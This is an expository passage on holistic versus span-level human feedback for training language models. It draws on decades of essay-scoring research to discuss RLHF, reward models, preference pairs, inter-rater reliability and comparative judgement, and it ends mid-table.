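# Holistic versus span-level human feedback for training language models

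## Ways of judging a text and how they train a model

Human feedback, in the training of language models, consists of people's judgements of a model's outputs, which developers use to change the model. A rater can give one verdict on a whole response (holistic feedback) or attach verdicts to marked passages within it (span-level feedback), and some forms fall between the two. Examiners have faced a similar choice for much longer. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, describe a British study from about 1934 in which ten teachers marked one set of school essays by overall impression and another set by separate criteria such as ideas, grammar and spelling. There are some ninety years of results about essays, but they apply to chatbots only by inference.

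### One answer, five judgements

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much rice to cook for six people, given a recipe that uses 300 g for four. The model replies:

> Four people need 300 g, so one person needs 75 g. For six people that makes 75 × 6 = 420 g. Rinse the rice first if you want the grains to stay separate.

The correct product is 450. The method is sound, though, and so is the tip about rinsing, which nobody asked for. A rater could judge this answer in at least five ways:

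- Give it a single score, say 3 out of 7 for overall quality. This is holistic scoring.
- Score several traits separately, for example 2 for accuracy, 6 for clarity and 5 for relevance. This is analytic scoring.
- Read a second answer, "You need 450 g", and choose the better of the two. This is comparative judgement, and the two answers with the choice attached form a preference pair.
- Highlight "420 g" as a fault and the sentence on rinsing as a strength, perhaps with a note on each. This is span-level feedback.
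- Label each step: the first sentence correct, the second incorrect, the third neutral. This is step-level feedback. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the usual labels as 1, −1 and 0.

Examiners use "holistic" in different senses. Haswell and Elliot use the word only where scorers try to apply one scale consistently and the final mark draws on at least two independent ratings. Park, in *Scoring Procedures for Assessing Writing*, calls scoring holistic if raters work from a rubric (a written list of criteria) and general impression marking if they do not. A looser usage requires only that one number cover the whole composition. Carr, in *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types*, took this to be the most common usage by 2000. An analytic scale, by contrast, has several subscales, which may or may not add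 up to a total.

### Extent, criteria and comparison

These formats differ in three ways that are easily confused: how much text the rater judges at once, how many criteria the rater applies, and whether the judgement is absolute or comparative.

| Judgement | Text judged at once | Criteria | Absolute or comparative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Whole answer | One (overall quality) | Absolute |
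| Trait scores | Whole answer | Several | Absolute |
| Choice between two answers | Whole answer | One (overall quality) | Comparative |
| Marked passages | Passage | One or several | Absolute |
| Step labels | Step | One (correctness) | Absolute |

A rater could also compare two answers on accuracy alone, or score a single paragraph on three traits. Some annotation forms mix formats. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022), labelers judged responses for InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model tuned to follow instructions. They gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read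 two responses to a query, highlighted what they liked and disliked in each, ticked boxes to explain each highlight (the list had 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one), and then chose the better response.

Analytic scoring and span-level feedback both break a verdict into parts, the first by quality and the second by place in the text. The 2 for accuracy in the rice example covers the whole answer, so a reader who sees only that number cannot tell which sentence holds the mistake. The highlight on "420 g" locates the mistake, but a highlight alone does not show whether the rater objected to the arithmetic or would have preferred the amount in cups. The tick boxes in CH-Wang and colleagues' form record the rater's reason.

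Scoring traits and marking passages also go wrong in different ways. An examiner scoring several traits can find it hard to keep them apart. Carr reports that the University of California, Los Angeles dropped an older essay scale in large part because raters had trouble telling content from organisation. (A related problem is the halo effect, in which an overall impression or one trait colours the scores for other traits.) Someone who marks passages has to decide where a fault begins and ends, and has nothing to highlight when the fault is an omission, such as a missing warning. So a finding that essay raters agree well, or badly, on trait scores does not necessarily hold for marked passages, though it is a reason to run the same test on them.

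A judgement can be absolute or comparative, however finely it divides the text. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) explains that comparison is appealing because people interpret the points on an absolute scale differently, so one rater's 5 may be another's 3, while a choice between two texts needs no shared scale. However, a comparison doesn't show how good either text is. The 420 g answer would win against one that recommended two kilos, but it would still be wrong. Lambert notes more generally that the chosen answer in a preference pair is often only better than the alternative shown. The two kinds of judgement can also conflict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lichtenstein and Slovic from 1971 on preference reversals, in which people chose A over B directly but gave B the higher rating.

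### From preference pairs to a trained model

According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. Some forms let raters record how strongly they prefer one response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers have often reduced the result to A or B before training. A developer who has only ratings can create pairs by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

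A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns such choices into scores. It assigns each text a strength p, greater than zero, and puts the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, so that p = e^r, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A text that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and a single score from this model has no meaning on its own.

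Examiners fit the same model to comparisons of student work. There each script has its own score, and the fitting procedure finds the scores that best account for the judges' decisions. A developer needs something more, because the language model will go on to write texts that nobody has compared. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs r. The usual starting point is a language model, with a new final layer that produces a single number. For each preference pair in which the rater chose A, training reduces the quantity

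loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

If a rater chose A over B, a reward model's loss is 0.31 when it scores A one point above B and 1.31 when it scores A one point below. Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns to give higher scores to the kind of response that raters choose.

Ouyang and colleagues set out what became the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

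1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts in all.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to a prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each one yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.
3. The model from step 1 wrote responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of responses that scored well. No person judged anything at this stage.

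The pairs in step 2 provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons would, because pairs from one ranking are highly correlated. When the team shuffled all the pairs and treated each as a separate data point, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Grouping the pairs by prompt solved the problem.

Step 3 has a known hazard, which is that the language model can drift towards text that the reward model overrates. To limit this the team subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that training maximised

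r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that the model from step 1 gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The reward in this pipeline is one number for the whole response, so it doesn't show which words raised or lowered it, a difficulty known as credit assignment. The team used the eleven yes-or-no judgements for evaluation and did not include them in the reward model's loss.

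*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, showed how to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward of a response equals β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π now denotes the best model for that reward. The prompt term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, so putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the language model directly, by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

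Finer judgements can be used in the same training methods. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite the passages an annotator had highlighted as disliked, one at a time, and used each version and the one before it as a preference pair. Step labels are more often used to train a reward model that scores every step. This is called process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which uses only the final answer.

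### How far raters agree

Kinnear and colleagues define reliability as how much of the variation in scores comes from genuine differences rather than measurement error. This is the share of the variation that would recur with other raters or on another occasion. Stemler (2004) notes in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* that reliability applies only to a particular set of judges using a particular instrument at a particular time, so high reliability in one study does not guarantee it in the next, even with the same rubric. Researchers estimate reliability in several ways, and the resulting figures are not interchangeable.

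The simplest measure of agreement between raters is percentage agreement, which is the number of cases that two raters rated the same divided by the number that both rated. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This is slightly above the 70% that Stemler cites as a typical guideline, but two people who chose between two answers by tossing coins would agree half the time.

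Kappa corrects for this. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. There are several definitions of chance. The plainest one in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for researchers, imagines each rater tossing a fair coin, which for two categories makes p_e equal to 0.5. On that definition the 72.6% works out at 0.226 / 0.5, or a kappa of about 0.45, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, calculates p_e from how often each rater used each category.

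Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one category is rare. Suppose two raters check 100 responses for violent content and each flags two, but they flag different ones. They agree on 96 of the 100. Since both answer "no" almost every time, chance alone would also produce about 96% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is slightly below zero. Most of the eleven yes-or-no traits in the InstructGPT work were similarly rare, and Ouyang and colleagues found no significant differences between models on them. Kappa also depends on how common each category is, so Stemler warns against comparing kappas from different studies unless those base rates match.

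For scores on a scale, researchers often report the correlation between two raters, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely their scores rise and fall together. If one rater gives four answers 7, 6, 5 and 4, and another gives them 5, 4, 3 and 2, the correlation is 1 and the percentage agreement is 0. The second rater differs only in severity, a steady tendency to score lower, so adding two points to each of that rater's scores removes the difference. Comparative judgement needs no adjustment for this kind of severity, because both raters would pick the same winner from any pair of the four answers.

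Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two sets of scores have in common, not the rate at which raters agree. The scores of the two raters above share 100% of their variance, though the raters never agree. People who write about essay scoring have sometimes confused these measures. Carr, for example, repeats an argument by Hamp-Lyons that a reliability coefficient of .70 means raters are in only 49% agreement.

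Comparative judgement needs a slightly different procedure for measuring reliability, because judges choose between two texts and give no scores to correlate. Researchers split the judges at random into two groups, fit the Bradley–Terry model to each group's decisions, and correlate the two sets of scores. Kinnear and colleagues call the result split-halves reliability and note that it tends to be low because each set of scores uses only half the data.

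### Pooling several raters

Averaging the scores of several raters makes the result more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average over k raters has reliability

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r = 0.5 and k = 4, then r_4 = (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Doubling the panel to eight raises this only to 0.89. From 1940, the English county of Devon used a panel of four in what Haswell and Elliot identify as the first genuinely holistic scoring in a real examination. The four teachers read each essay quickly and independently, and the final mark was their average.

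*A standard for test reliability in group research* (Ellis, 2012) sets out the formula's conditions. In the simplest case, the added raters must be effectively interchangeable with the existing ones. Calculating what more raters would achieve is futile when no similar ones can exist, as when the raters are a child's parents. The number put into the formula must also be a reliability coefficient, not a percentage agreement. Pooling cancels only errors that differ from rater to rater, so if everyone on the panel overrates long answers, a larger panel will still overrate them, and more consistently.

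### Reliability and validity

That last case is a failure of validity, which is the degree to which scores measure what their users take them to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as actionable. Each annotator could give the same ratings month after month and pass a consistency check, even though the three are rating different things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists more familiar failures in preference data: longer answers look more helpful to raters, and raters may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Raters who all shared one of these habits would still agree closely with each other.

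Raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording, different interpretations and different values, which more careful rating would not remove. Ghafouri and colleagues also worry that some raters have no stable preference on a question and answer because the form requires it. In their tests, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that raters probably do have real preferences in the many comparisons where quality clearly differs, and see the problem mainly in ambiguous and value-laden judgements.

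Low reliability limits validity. By a classical formula that Ellis reproduces, the correlation between two measures equals the correlation between their error-free values, multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A score with a reliability of 0.5 can therefore be expected to correlate at no more than √0.5, about 0.71, with even a perfect measure of the same quality. High reliability, however, does not guarantee validity. Carr cites a 1990 review by Huot, who found that research on holistic scoring had concentrated on reliability and had sometimes equated it with validity.

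The InstructGPT project ran into both problems. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user first in the training comparisons, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a preference meant something different at each stage even though the format was the same. Early on, they also asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a response denigrates a protected class. These take less guesswork, but the team describes them as proxies for harm.

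## The case for one judgement of the whole text

Examiners who defend holistic scoring accept that one person's verdict on an essay is unreliable. They propose keeping each verdict quick, so that several people can judge the same essay, and averaging the results. They also believe that an overall verdict captures something separate scores miss, because the quality of a text depends on how its parts work together. There is strong evidence from essays for averaging, but less for this second claim.

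### Quality as a property of the whole

Stephen Wiseman, who became chief examiner for the county of Devon in 1947, had often marked school essays by separate criteria and found that the obvious best essay did not get the highest mark. Haswell and Elliot quote his explanation that "the total gestalt is more than the sum of the parts" (a gestalt is a pattern perceived as a whole). An analytic total is usually a weighted sum, in which a good mark for organisation adds the same amount whatever the content. Readers may not value texts that way. The clear layout of the rice answer in the previous section is worth less once someone notices that it leads to 420 g. No set of weights can express this, but a person who reads the whole answer and gives it one score can allow for it.

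Sarah Freedman tested a similar idea in the 1970s. Stanford students rewrote 32 essays to make them strong or weak in content, organisation, mechanics and sentence structure, and teachers gave each version a single score on a four-point scale. Haswell and Elliot report that strong content added 1.06 points on average, good mechanics about half a point and good sentence structure about a quarter of a point. They also report that the effects of mechanics and sentence structure depended on how well organised the essay was, which a weighted sum of separate scores would not capture.

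Scores for the separate parts can still predict much of the overall judgement, though. In 1966 Percival found that a combination of four part measures (fluency, effective language, accurate composition and spelling) correlated with markers' general impressions at 0.93 for boys and 0.81 for girls. The parts therefore accounted for roughly 86% and 66% of the variance in those impressions. Some of the rest must be rater error, so any quality beyond the parts could account for only a fairly small share.

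Defenders of whole judgements also distrust detailed criteria. Exam boards in England have tried to make essay marking more reliable through long mark schemes, training and monitoring. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) reports that these efforts have succeeded less than the boards hoped, and that more detailed schemes may narrow teaching to whatever gains marks. This suggests that a language model trained against a detailed rubric might learn to satisfy the rubric and little else. A single overall judgement avoids that risk, although a model can also learn to exploit raters' general impressions.

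### Early trials of pooled marking

Impression marking is fast. In December 1963 about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay for the College Board, the American admissions testing body, and 145 readers read them all in the following week (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964, *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963*). Even with one reading per essay, that is about 550 essays each. The argument for pooling several markers' judgements depends on this speed. Walland and Benton explain that exam boards typically employ one marker per essay because detailed schemes take so long to apply, and that with quicker judgements they could employ several at the same cost.

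Hartog, Rhodes and Burt published the first large trial of pooling in *The Marks of Examiners* (1936). The trial, held in about 1934, involved ten teachers and two sets of 75 essays. The impression marks, which the teachers gave out of 100 without a marking scheme, were more spread out than the criterion marks, which were more lenient. Later examiners built on the finding that several impression marks added together were more reliable than one rater's mark. Burt, who contributed the statistics, recognised that a total impression still results from distinguishable elements, which readers may value very differently.

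Devon put this into practice from 1940 with a four-marker system for pupils near the borderline in the 11-plus, the secondary school entrance exam. These were about 2,500 children whose short-answer scores fell in the middle third. Each of the four teachers gave a mark on a 13-point scale. Wiseman described the system in 1949 and credited its design to his predecessor, R. K. Robertson. According to *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, Wiseman did not want the markers to agree, because he argued that as long as each was self-consistent, their differences gave a truer all-round picture of the child. He reported reliabilities of up to 0.946, which later researchers have questioned.

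Douglas Finlayson's 1951 study of 197 Edinburgh children gives one reason for caution about such figures. He estimated that if a team of four marked the same essays twice, its two sets of pooled marks would correlate at 0.94. But children write better on some days than on others. When he allowed for this as well as for differences between markers, the reliability of one essay with three markers was 0.79. A second essay from each child would raise it to 0.88. Coffman's *On the Validity of Essay Tests of Achievement* (1966) likewise distinguishes the reliability of the reading from the reliability of the score.

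Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman dealt with both sources of error in *The Measurement of Writing Ability* (1966). Each student wrote five essays, and five readers scored each essay on a three-point scale. Twenty-five such scores can add up to any total from 25 to 75, so coarse judgements can still produce a fine scale. The researchers concluded that rapid holistic scoring was reliable and supplied information that objective tests did not. They used the scores as a research standard for checking shorter tests, and few examinations could provide twenty-five readings per candidate.

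Britton, Martin and Rosen's *Multiple Marking of English Compositions* (1966) was closer to ordinary practice. Three markers each gave a quick mark out of 20 to 500 scripts that pupils of 16 and 17 had written for the 1964 O-level examination. The markers had short written instructions and no briefing or discussion. Their pooled marks had a reliability of 0.77, higher than that of two Cambridge board markers using their usual analytical method. Haswell and Elliot consider this the most convincing support for pooled holistic scoring in large examinations up to that time. However, the Spearman–Brown formula, applied in reverse, gives a reliability of only about 0.53 for one impression marker, so much of the panel's advantage came from its size. The trial does not show how one impression marker would compare with one analytical marker.

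### Does averaging only produce consistency?

Cox objected in 1967 that multiple marking brings no greater agreement about the value of essays and is "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Ofqual credits the reply to Pilliner, who showed in 1969 that the objection holds only when examiners are highly self-consistent and strongly disagree with one another. If two examiners always love an essay and two always hate it, their average will be stable but match nobody's opinion. When examiners agree fairly well, the average reflects the team's consensus, and a larger team makes it more reliable.

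Wood and Quinn had ten examiners mark 100 O-level English scripts by impression. They suggested in 1976 that correlations of about 0.50 to 0.60 between examiners are high enough to answer Cox, while leaving room for useful differences of opinion. Britton's trial implies a correlation of 0.53, just inside that range.

American examiners put more effort into making raters agree. From 1943, Paul Diederich had two readers at the University of Chicago agree on criteria and a scale, practise on the same four or five papers, and reread together any paper on which their marks differed too much. He expected about one paper in ten or twelve to need rereading. Developers who tell labelers what to prioritize, as the InstructGPT team did, are closer to the Chicago practice than to Devon's. Such training should raise the correlation between raters, but part of the gain may come from raters following a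 common rule rather than judging quality better.

### Fifty-three readers and three hundred papers

Diederich, French and Carlton later studied grading without any such control in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961). They recruited 53 distinguished readers from six fields: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability on a scale of nine grades.

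Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. More than half of the variability in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers. Sharing a profession did little to increase agreement, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

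The team then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind a large table of correlations. Here the correlations were between readers, so each factor represents a set of readers who tend to grade alike. The team found five such "schools of thought" and used the readers' comments on the papers to name them ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. The largest, ideas, had 16 of the 53 readers.

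Diederich went on to develop a popular analytic scale from this work, and the five schools are an obvious argument for scoring traits separately. But Haswell and Elliot stress a result from the report's appendix. The factors were correlated, and an analysis of those correlations pointed to a single second-order factor, meaning one factor underlying the others. The agreement that the separate schools did not explain was concentrated on one dimension of writing, which Haswell and Elliot take to be the holistic score, verified empirically. An earlier study of 20 readers and 38 essays is consistent with this interpretation. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found one large general factor and three weak group factors, which they thought might be due to chance.

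The single factor is good evidence that readers with different priorities were responding partly to the same thing, but it is harder to say what that thing was. It may have been how the parts work together, or students who have good ideas may also tend to spell well. It may even have been something as superficial as length, which later researchers found to predict holistic scores.

### What a larger panel removes

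A correlation of 0.31 sounds hopeless, but averaging improves it quickly. Suppose each grade is the sum of something all readers respond to, with a variance of 0.31, and an error peculiar to the reader, with a variance of 0.69. Averaging k readers leaves the first part alone and divides the second by k, so the reliability of the average is

0.31 / (0.31 + 0.69/k),

which is the Spearman–Brown formula in another form. Its condition that readers be interchangeable holds for panels that draw at random on the same mix of people, but not for nine lawyers or nine members of one school of thought.

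The last column of the table below adds an invented assumption that 0.06 of the 0.31 comes from a taste shared by all readers but unrelated to quality, such as a liking for long papers.

| Readers | Reliability of the average | Share of variance due to quality, if 0.06 is shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 53 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

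On this estimate, the average grade from all 53 readers would be highly repeatable, even though almost every paper received at least seven different grades. But adding readers would not remove the bias. As the panel grows, reliability approaches 1, while the share due to quality levels off at 0.25/0.31, or about 81%.

Recent British research has found smaller gains from second markers than the early trials did. Ofqual describes a study by Black that used 512,224 marks from live examinations in six subjects and found only small improvements. This doesn't necessarily contradict the older results, because Black examined marks for individual questions of many types, and a second marker adds little where one is already reliable. Doubling the markers raises a reliability of 0.9 only to about 0.95. Essays leave more room for improvement, and chatbot answers may too, given how often InstructGPT's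 labelers disagreed.

### Comparative judgement

Comparative judgement keeps the single overall verdict, but judges choose the better of two texts instead of scoring each on a scale. L. L. Thurstone set out the underlying theory in 1927, and Pollitt and Murray brought it into educational assessment in 1995. Judges get only a very short instruction, such as "The better writing?", and each text is compared with several others, usually by different judges.

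*Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* reviews the arguments for comparative judgement (CJ). Advocates value the absence of a rubric because nobody has to write one or train people to use it, and judges can apply their own expertise to qualities that are hard to define. Many judges contribute to each score, so no single person's preferences dominate. One group of researchers asked judges to note their reasons and classed 93.5% of the comments as relevant to the quality being assessed. Another group had judges think aloud and found that they mostly attended to relevant features, although handwriting also had some influence.

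Reported reliabilities are mostly high. They averaged between 0.85 and 0.91 across year groups for more than 55,000 texts by British primary school pupils, but a study of 35 texts by learners of English reached only 0.72 after about 20 comparisons per text. *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) compared the method with benchmark rating, in which raters rate each text against a few chosen examples. The two sets of scores were highly consistent and appeared to measure the same thing, though the benchmark ratings bunched towards the middle of the scale.

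Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) are more sceptical. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, they point out that use of the method is spreading, including into high-stakes tests, based on relatively little research.

### The dispute over scale separation reliability

Most of these figures are not correlations between raters. Researchers usually report scale separation reliability, or SSR, which they calculate from the fitted scores alone:

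SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD².

SD² is the variance of the texts' estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If SD² is 4 and MSE is 0.8, then SSR is (4 − 0.8)/4, or 0.80.

Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, checked what this number means by splitting the judges of 26 assessor groups into halves. SSR was a good guide to how well the scores from the two halves would correlate. It had mixed results as a measure of correlation with the true scores, which the study could only approximate with the scores from the full set of judges.

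Reliability depends heavily on the number of comparisons. A meta-analysis of 49 assessments concluded that each text needs to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues, who reanalysed 101 datasets, recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are texts. Each text then appears in about 20, because every comparison involves two. Across the datasets, the median scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.91, while the median split-halves reliability was 0.79. Part of this gap arises because split-halves reliability is calculated from half the data, but they still advise researchers to require an SSR of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. In one extreme case, with nine novice judges, SSR was 0.76 and split-halves reliability was 0.26.

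Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, are stricter, recommending at least 41 comparisons per text. With few comparisons, lucky wins and unlucky losses spread out the estimated scores, and some of that spread can be counted as real differences in quality, which makes SSR too high. In simulations where 30 texts were all equally good, so that true reliability was zero, SSR remained too high until each text had appeared in about 25 comparisons. In more realistic simulations, SSR was usually accurate or a little low on average, but it could still be too high in individual runs.

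The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Crompvoets and colleagues think 41 comparisons per text are necessary to trust the estimate of reliability, but they accept that a scale may be reliable with fewer. The researchers also agree that SSR is too high when software picks each new pair based on earlier results. In Kinnear and colleagues' data, these adaptive studies had an average SSR of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for other studies in the same range of comparisons per text. An influential early claim that comparative judgement is more reliable than rubrics came from an adaptive study.

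More comparisons do not raise reliability much when people want different things. Three of Kinnear and colleagues' datasets had an SSR below 0.8 although each item appeared in more than 100 comparisons. In all three, members of the public chose between samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza.

### Pooling by a reward model

Preference training uses far fewer judgements per text than any of these guidelines allow. In the simplest dataset, each response appears in one pair. In the InstructGPT project, each response was in three to eight comparisons, but all from the same ranking. Examiners could not give marks from so few judgements. If they used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a separate score for each script, a script that had won its only comparison would have no finite best-fitting score, because raising its score would always improve the fit.

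A reward model avoids the problem because it computes all its scores with the same parameters, so training on a judgement about one response also changes the scores of similar responses to other prompts. The following claims about this pooling are inferences from the statistics and the essay research, not results from experiments on reward models.

Suppose the training data contain many pairs in which one answer has correct arithmetic, the other does not, and the two are otherwise alike. If raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 80%, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, between the two scores. The wrong labels on one pair in five do little harm, because the model still scores the correct answer higher. The standard error of the observed percentage is 4 points with 100 such pairs and 0.4 points with 10,000. Raters'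 random errors cancel out across prompts, much as examiners' errors cancel out across a panel.

When developers collect training data, extra raters are better used to judge new pairs than to judge the same pairs again. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each picked some underlying consensus answer with the same probability on every pair, and erred independently, then each picked it about 84% of the time, and a majority of three would pick it about 93% of the time. An examiner has to pay for the second and third readings because a particular student's mark depends on them. A developer can spend the same money on three times as many pairs, which also brings in new prompts and new kinds of mistake. Several raters are easier to justify for the pairs held back to test a reward model, because on the same assumptions even a model that always chose the consensus answer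 would match a single labeler only 84% of the time.

Pooling judgements does not remove a bias that raters share. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to add about 0.41 points for the extra length, and more data of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise. The bias does more harm in training than in an examination, where it only distorts the grades of essays already written, because the language model learns to produce whatever scores higher.

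Pooling also depends on similar cases recurring. If a rater accepts a wrong date in an answer about an obscure treaty, perhaps no other pair in the dataset will offset the error. The reward model can correct the error only if it can already detect that the date is wrong.

Disagreement between groups of raters is the hardest case, and Cox's objection has some force here. If 70% of raters prefer brief answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, an ordinary reward model learns a preference for brevity of about 0.85 points and applies it to everyone. If the groups are equal in size, it learns no preference, which matches neither group. Diederich's five schools at least shared a common factor that the average could express. Raters of chatbot answers probably share more when judging a sum than when judging a poem.

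## The case for separate scores and marked passages

Averaging over many raters can make an overall score dependable, but the recipient still does not know the reasons for it. Haswell and Elliot report that even Wiseman, who preferred impression marking for examinations, granted that analytic methods have "obvious advantages" for teaching. Supporters of separate scores argue that a single score mixes qualities that raters weigh differently, and that neither a student nor a training algorithm can work out from it what to change.

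### Weights that nobody states

Suppose two raters agree that an essay deserves 5 out of 5 for ideas and 2 for grammar. One thinks ideas are 80% of good writing and gives an overall score of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. The other puts ideas at 40% and gives 3.2. Their overall scores differ only because they weight the criteria differently. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays*, point out that raters who use different weights can also arrive at the same score.

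Raters also seem to attend to different things in different settings. Carr cites a 1990 review in which Huot concluded that content and organisation influence holistic raters most. But in a 1984 study of intermediate learners of English, Homburg accounted for 84% of the variance in holistic scores with five objective measures, such as error rates and words per sentence. None of the five measured content, so Carr infers that the raters probably focused on language. The raters in Huot's review and those in Homburg's study may have understood "overall quality" differently.

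Separate scores make the weighting explicit, because someone has to choose the weights before adding the scores up. That person can later change the weights without asking anyone to reread the texts. A developer who has only preference pairs may need new ones if they decide that accuracy should count for more.

### The Diederich scale

Paul Diederich published the best-known set of weights in 1966, drawing on his study of 53 readers. On his scale, the rater places an essay at one of five levels for each of eight qualities. Ideas and organisation count double, so each is worth 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 points. Wording, flavor (roughly, style and personality), usage, punctuation, spelling and handwriting are worth 1 to 5 points each, which makes the maximum total 50.

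Counting levels from the bottom, an essay at the top level for ideas and organisation and the second level for everything else gets 20 + 12 = 32 points. An essay at the second level for ideas and organisation and the fourth for everything else gets 8 + 24 = 32. Like a holistic score, the total doesn't show how the two essays differ, so the diagnostic value of the scale is in the eight separate scores.

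Diederich seems to have seen it that way. According to *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014), he meant the scale as a "common vocabulary" that would help teachers resolve their differences, in contrast to the "blur" of general impression. Two teachers who gave an essay 32 and 24 could compare their scores line by line and see where they disagreed. Researchers used the scale for more than two decades, often just to grade papers, but it has since fallen out of favour. Critics, once including Haswell, accused Diederich's original study of reducing writing to a few factors. Haswell came to think this criticism unfair after reading Diederich's unpublished work, which includes a draft student record with 97 items.

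Nothing in a scoring scale shows that its weights are right. In 1981 Jacobs and colleagues published a profile for second-language writers that gives 30 of its 100 points to content, 25 to language use, 20 each to organisation and vocabulary, and 5 to mechanics. Diederich's scale, by contrast, gives 30% of its total to punctuation, spelling and handwriting. Because the weights are printed, anyone can see this difference and argue about it. The printed weights can still mislead. If every essay in a batch gets the same mark for ideas, doubling that mark does not change the ranking.

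### Writers with uneven skills

Second-language writers provide the best evidence for separate scores. Park explains that their skills may develop at different rates, so a learner may organise an argument well in poor grammar, or write correct sentences in no logical order. Multiple-trait scoring is meant to record these differences. It is a form of analytic scoring that uses a few scales written for a particular kind of task. For example, the Michigan Writing Assessment guide has separate six-point scales for ideas and arguments, rhetorical features, and language control.

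Carr describes two studies that found such unevenness. In 1990, Kroll examined 100 essays by advanced learners and found that ratings of organisation and coherence had almost no correlation (0.083) with measures of grammatical accuracy. In Vaughan's 1991 study, problems with language accounted for a third of raters' shared negative comments on one student's essay and all of them on another's.

Lee and colleagues tried to find out how common uneven profiles are. Raters scored 930 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language on six traits, and the team looked for examinees whose six scores did not fit the pattern that statistical models predicted. These made up about 13% of examinees on one essay topic and 11% on the other. The team then grouped them by profile. Two of the groups from the first topic had these average scores:

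| Group | Development (of 6) | Organisation (of 6) | Grammar (of 5) | Mechanics (of 5) | Holistic (of 6) |
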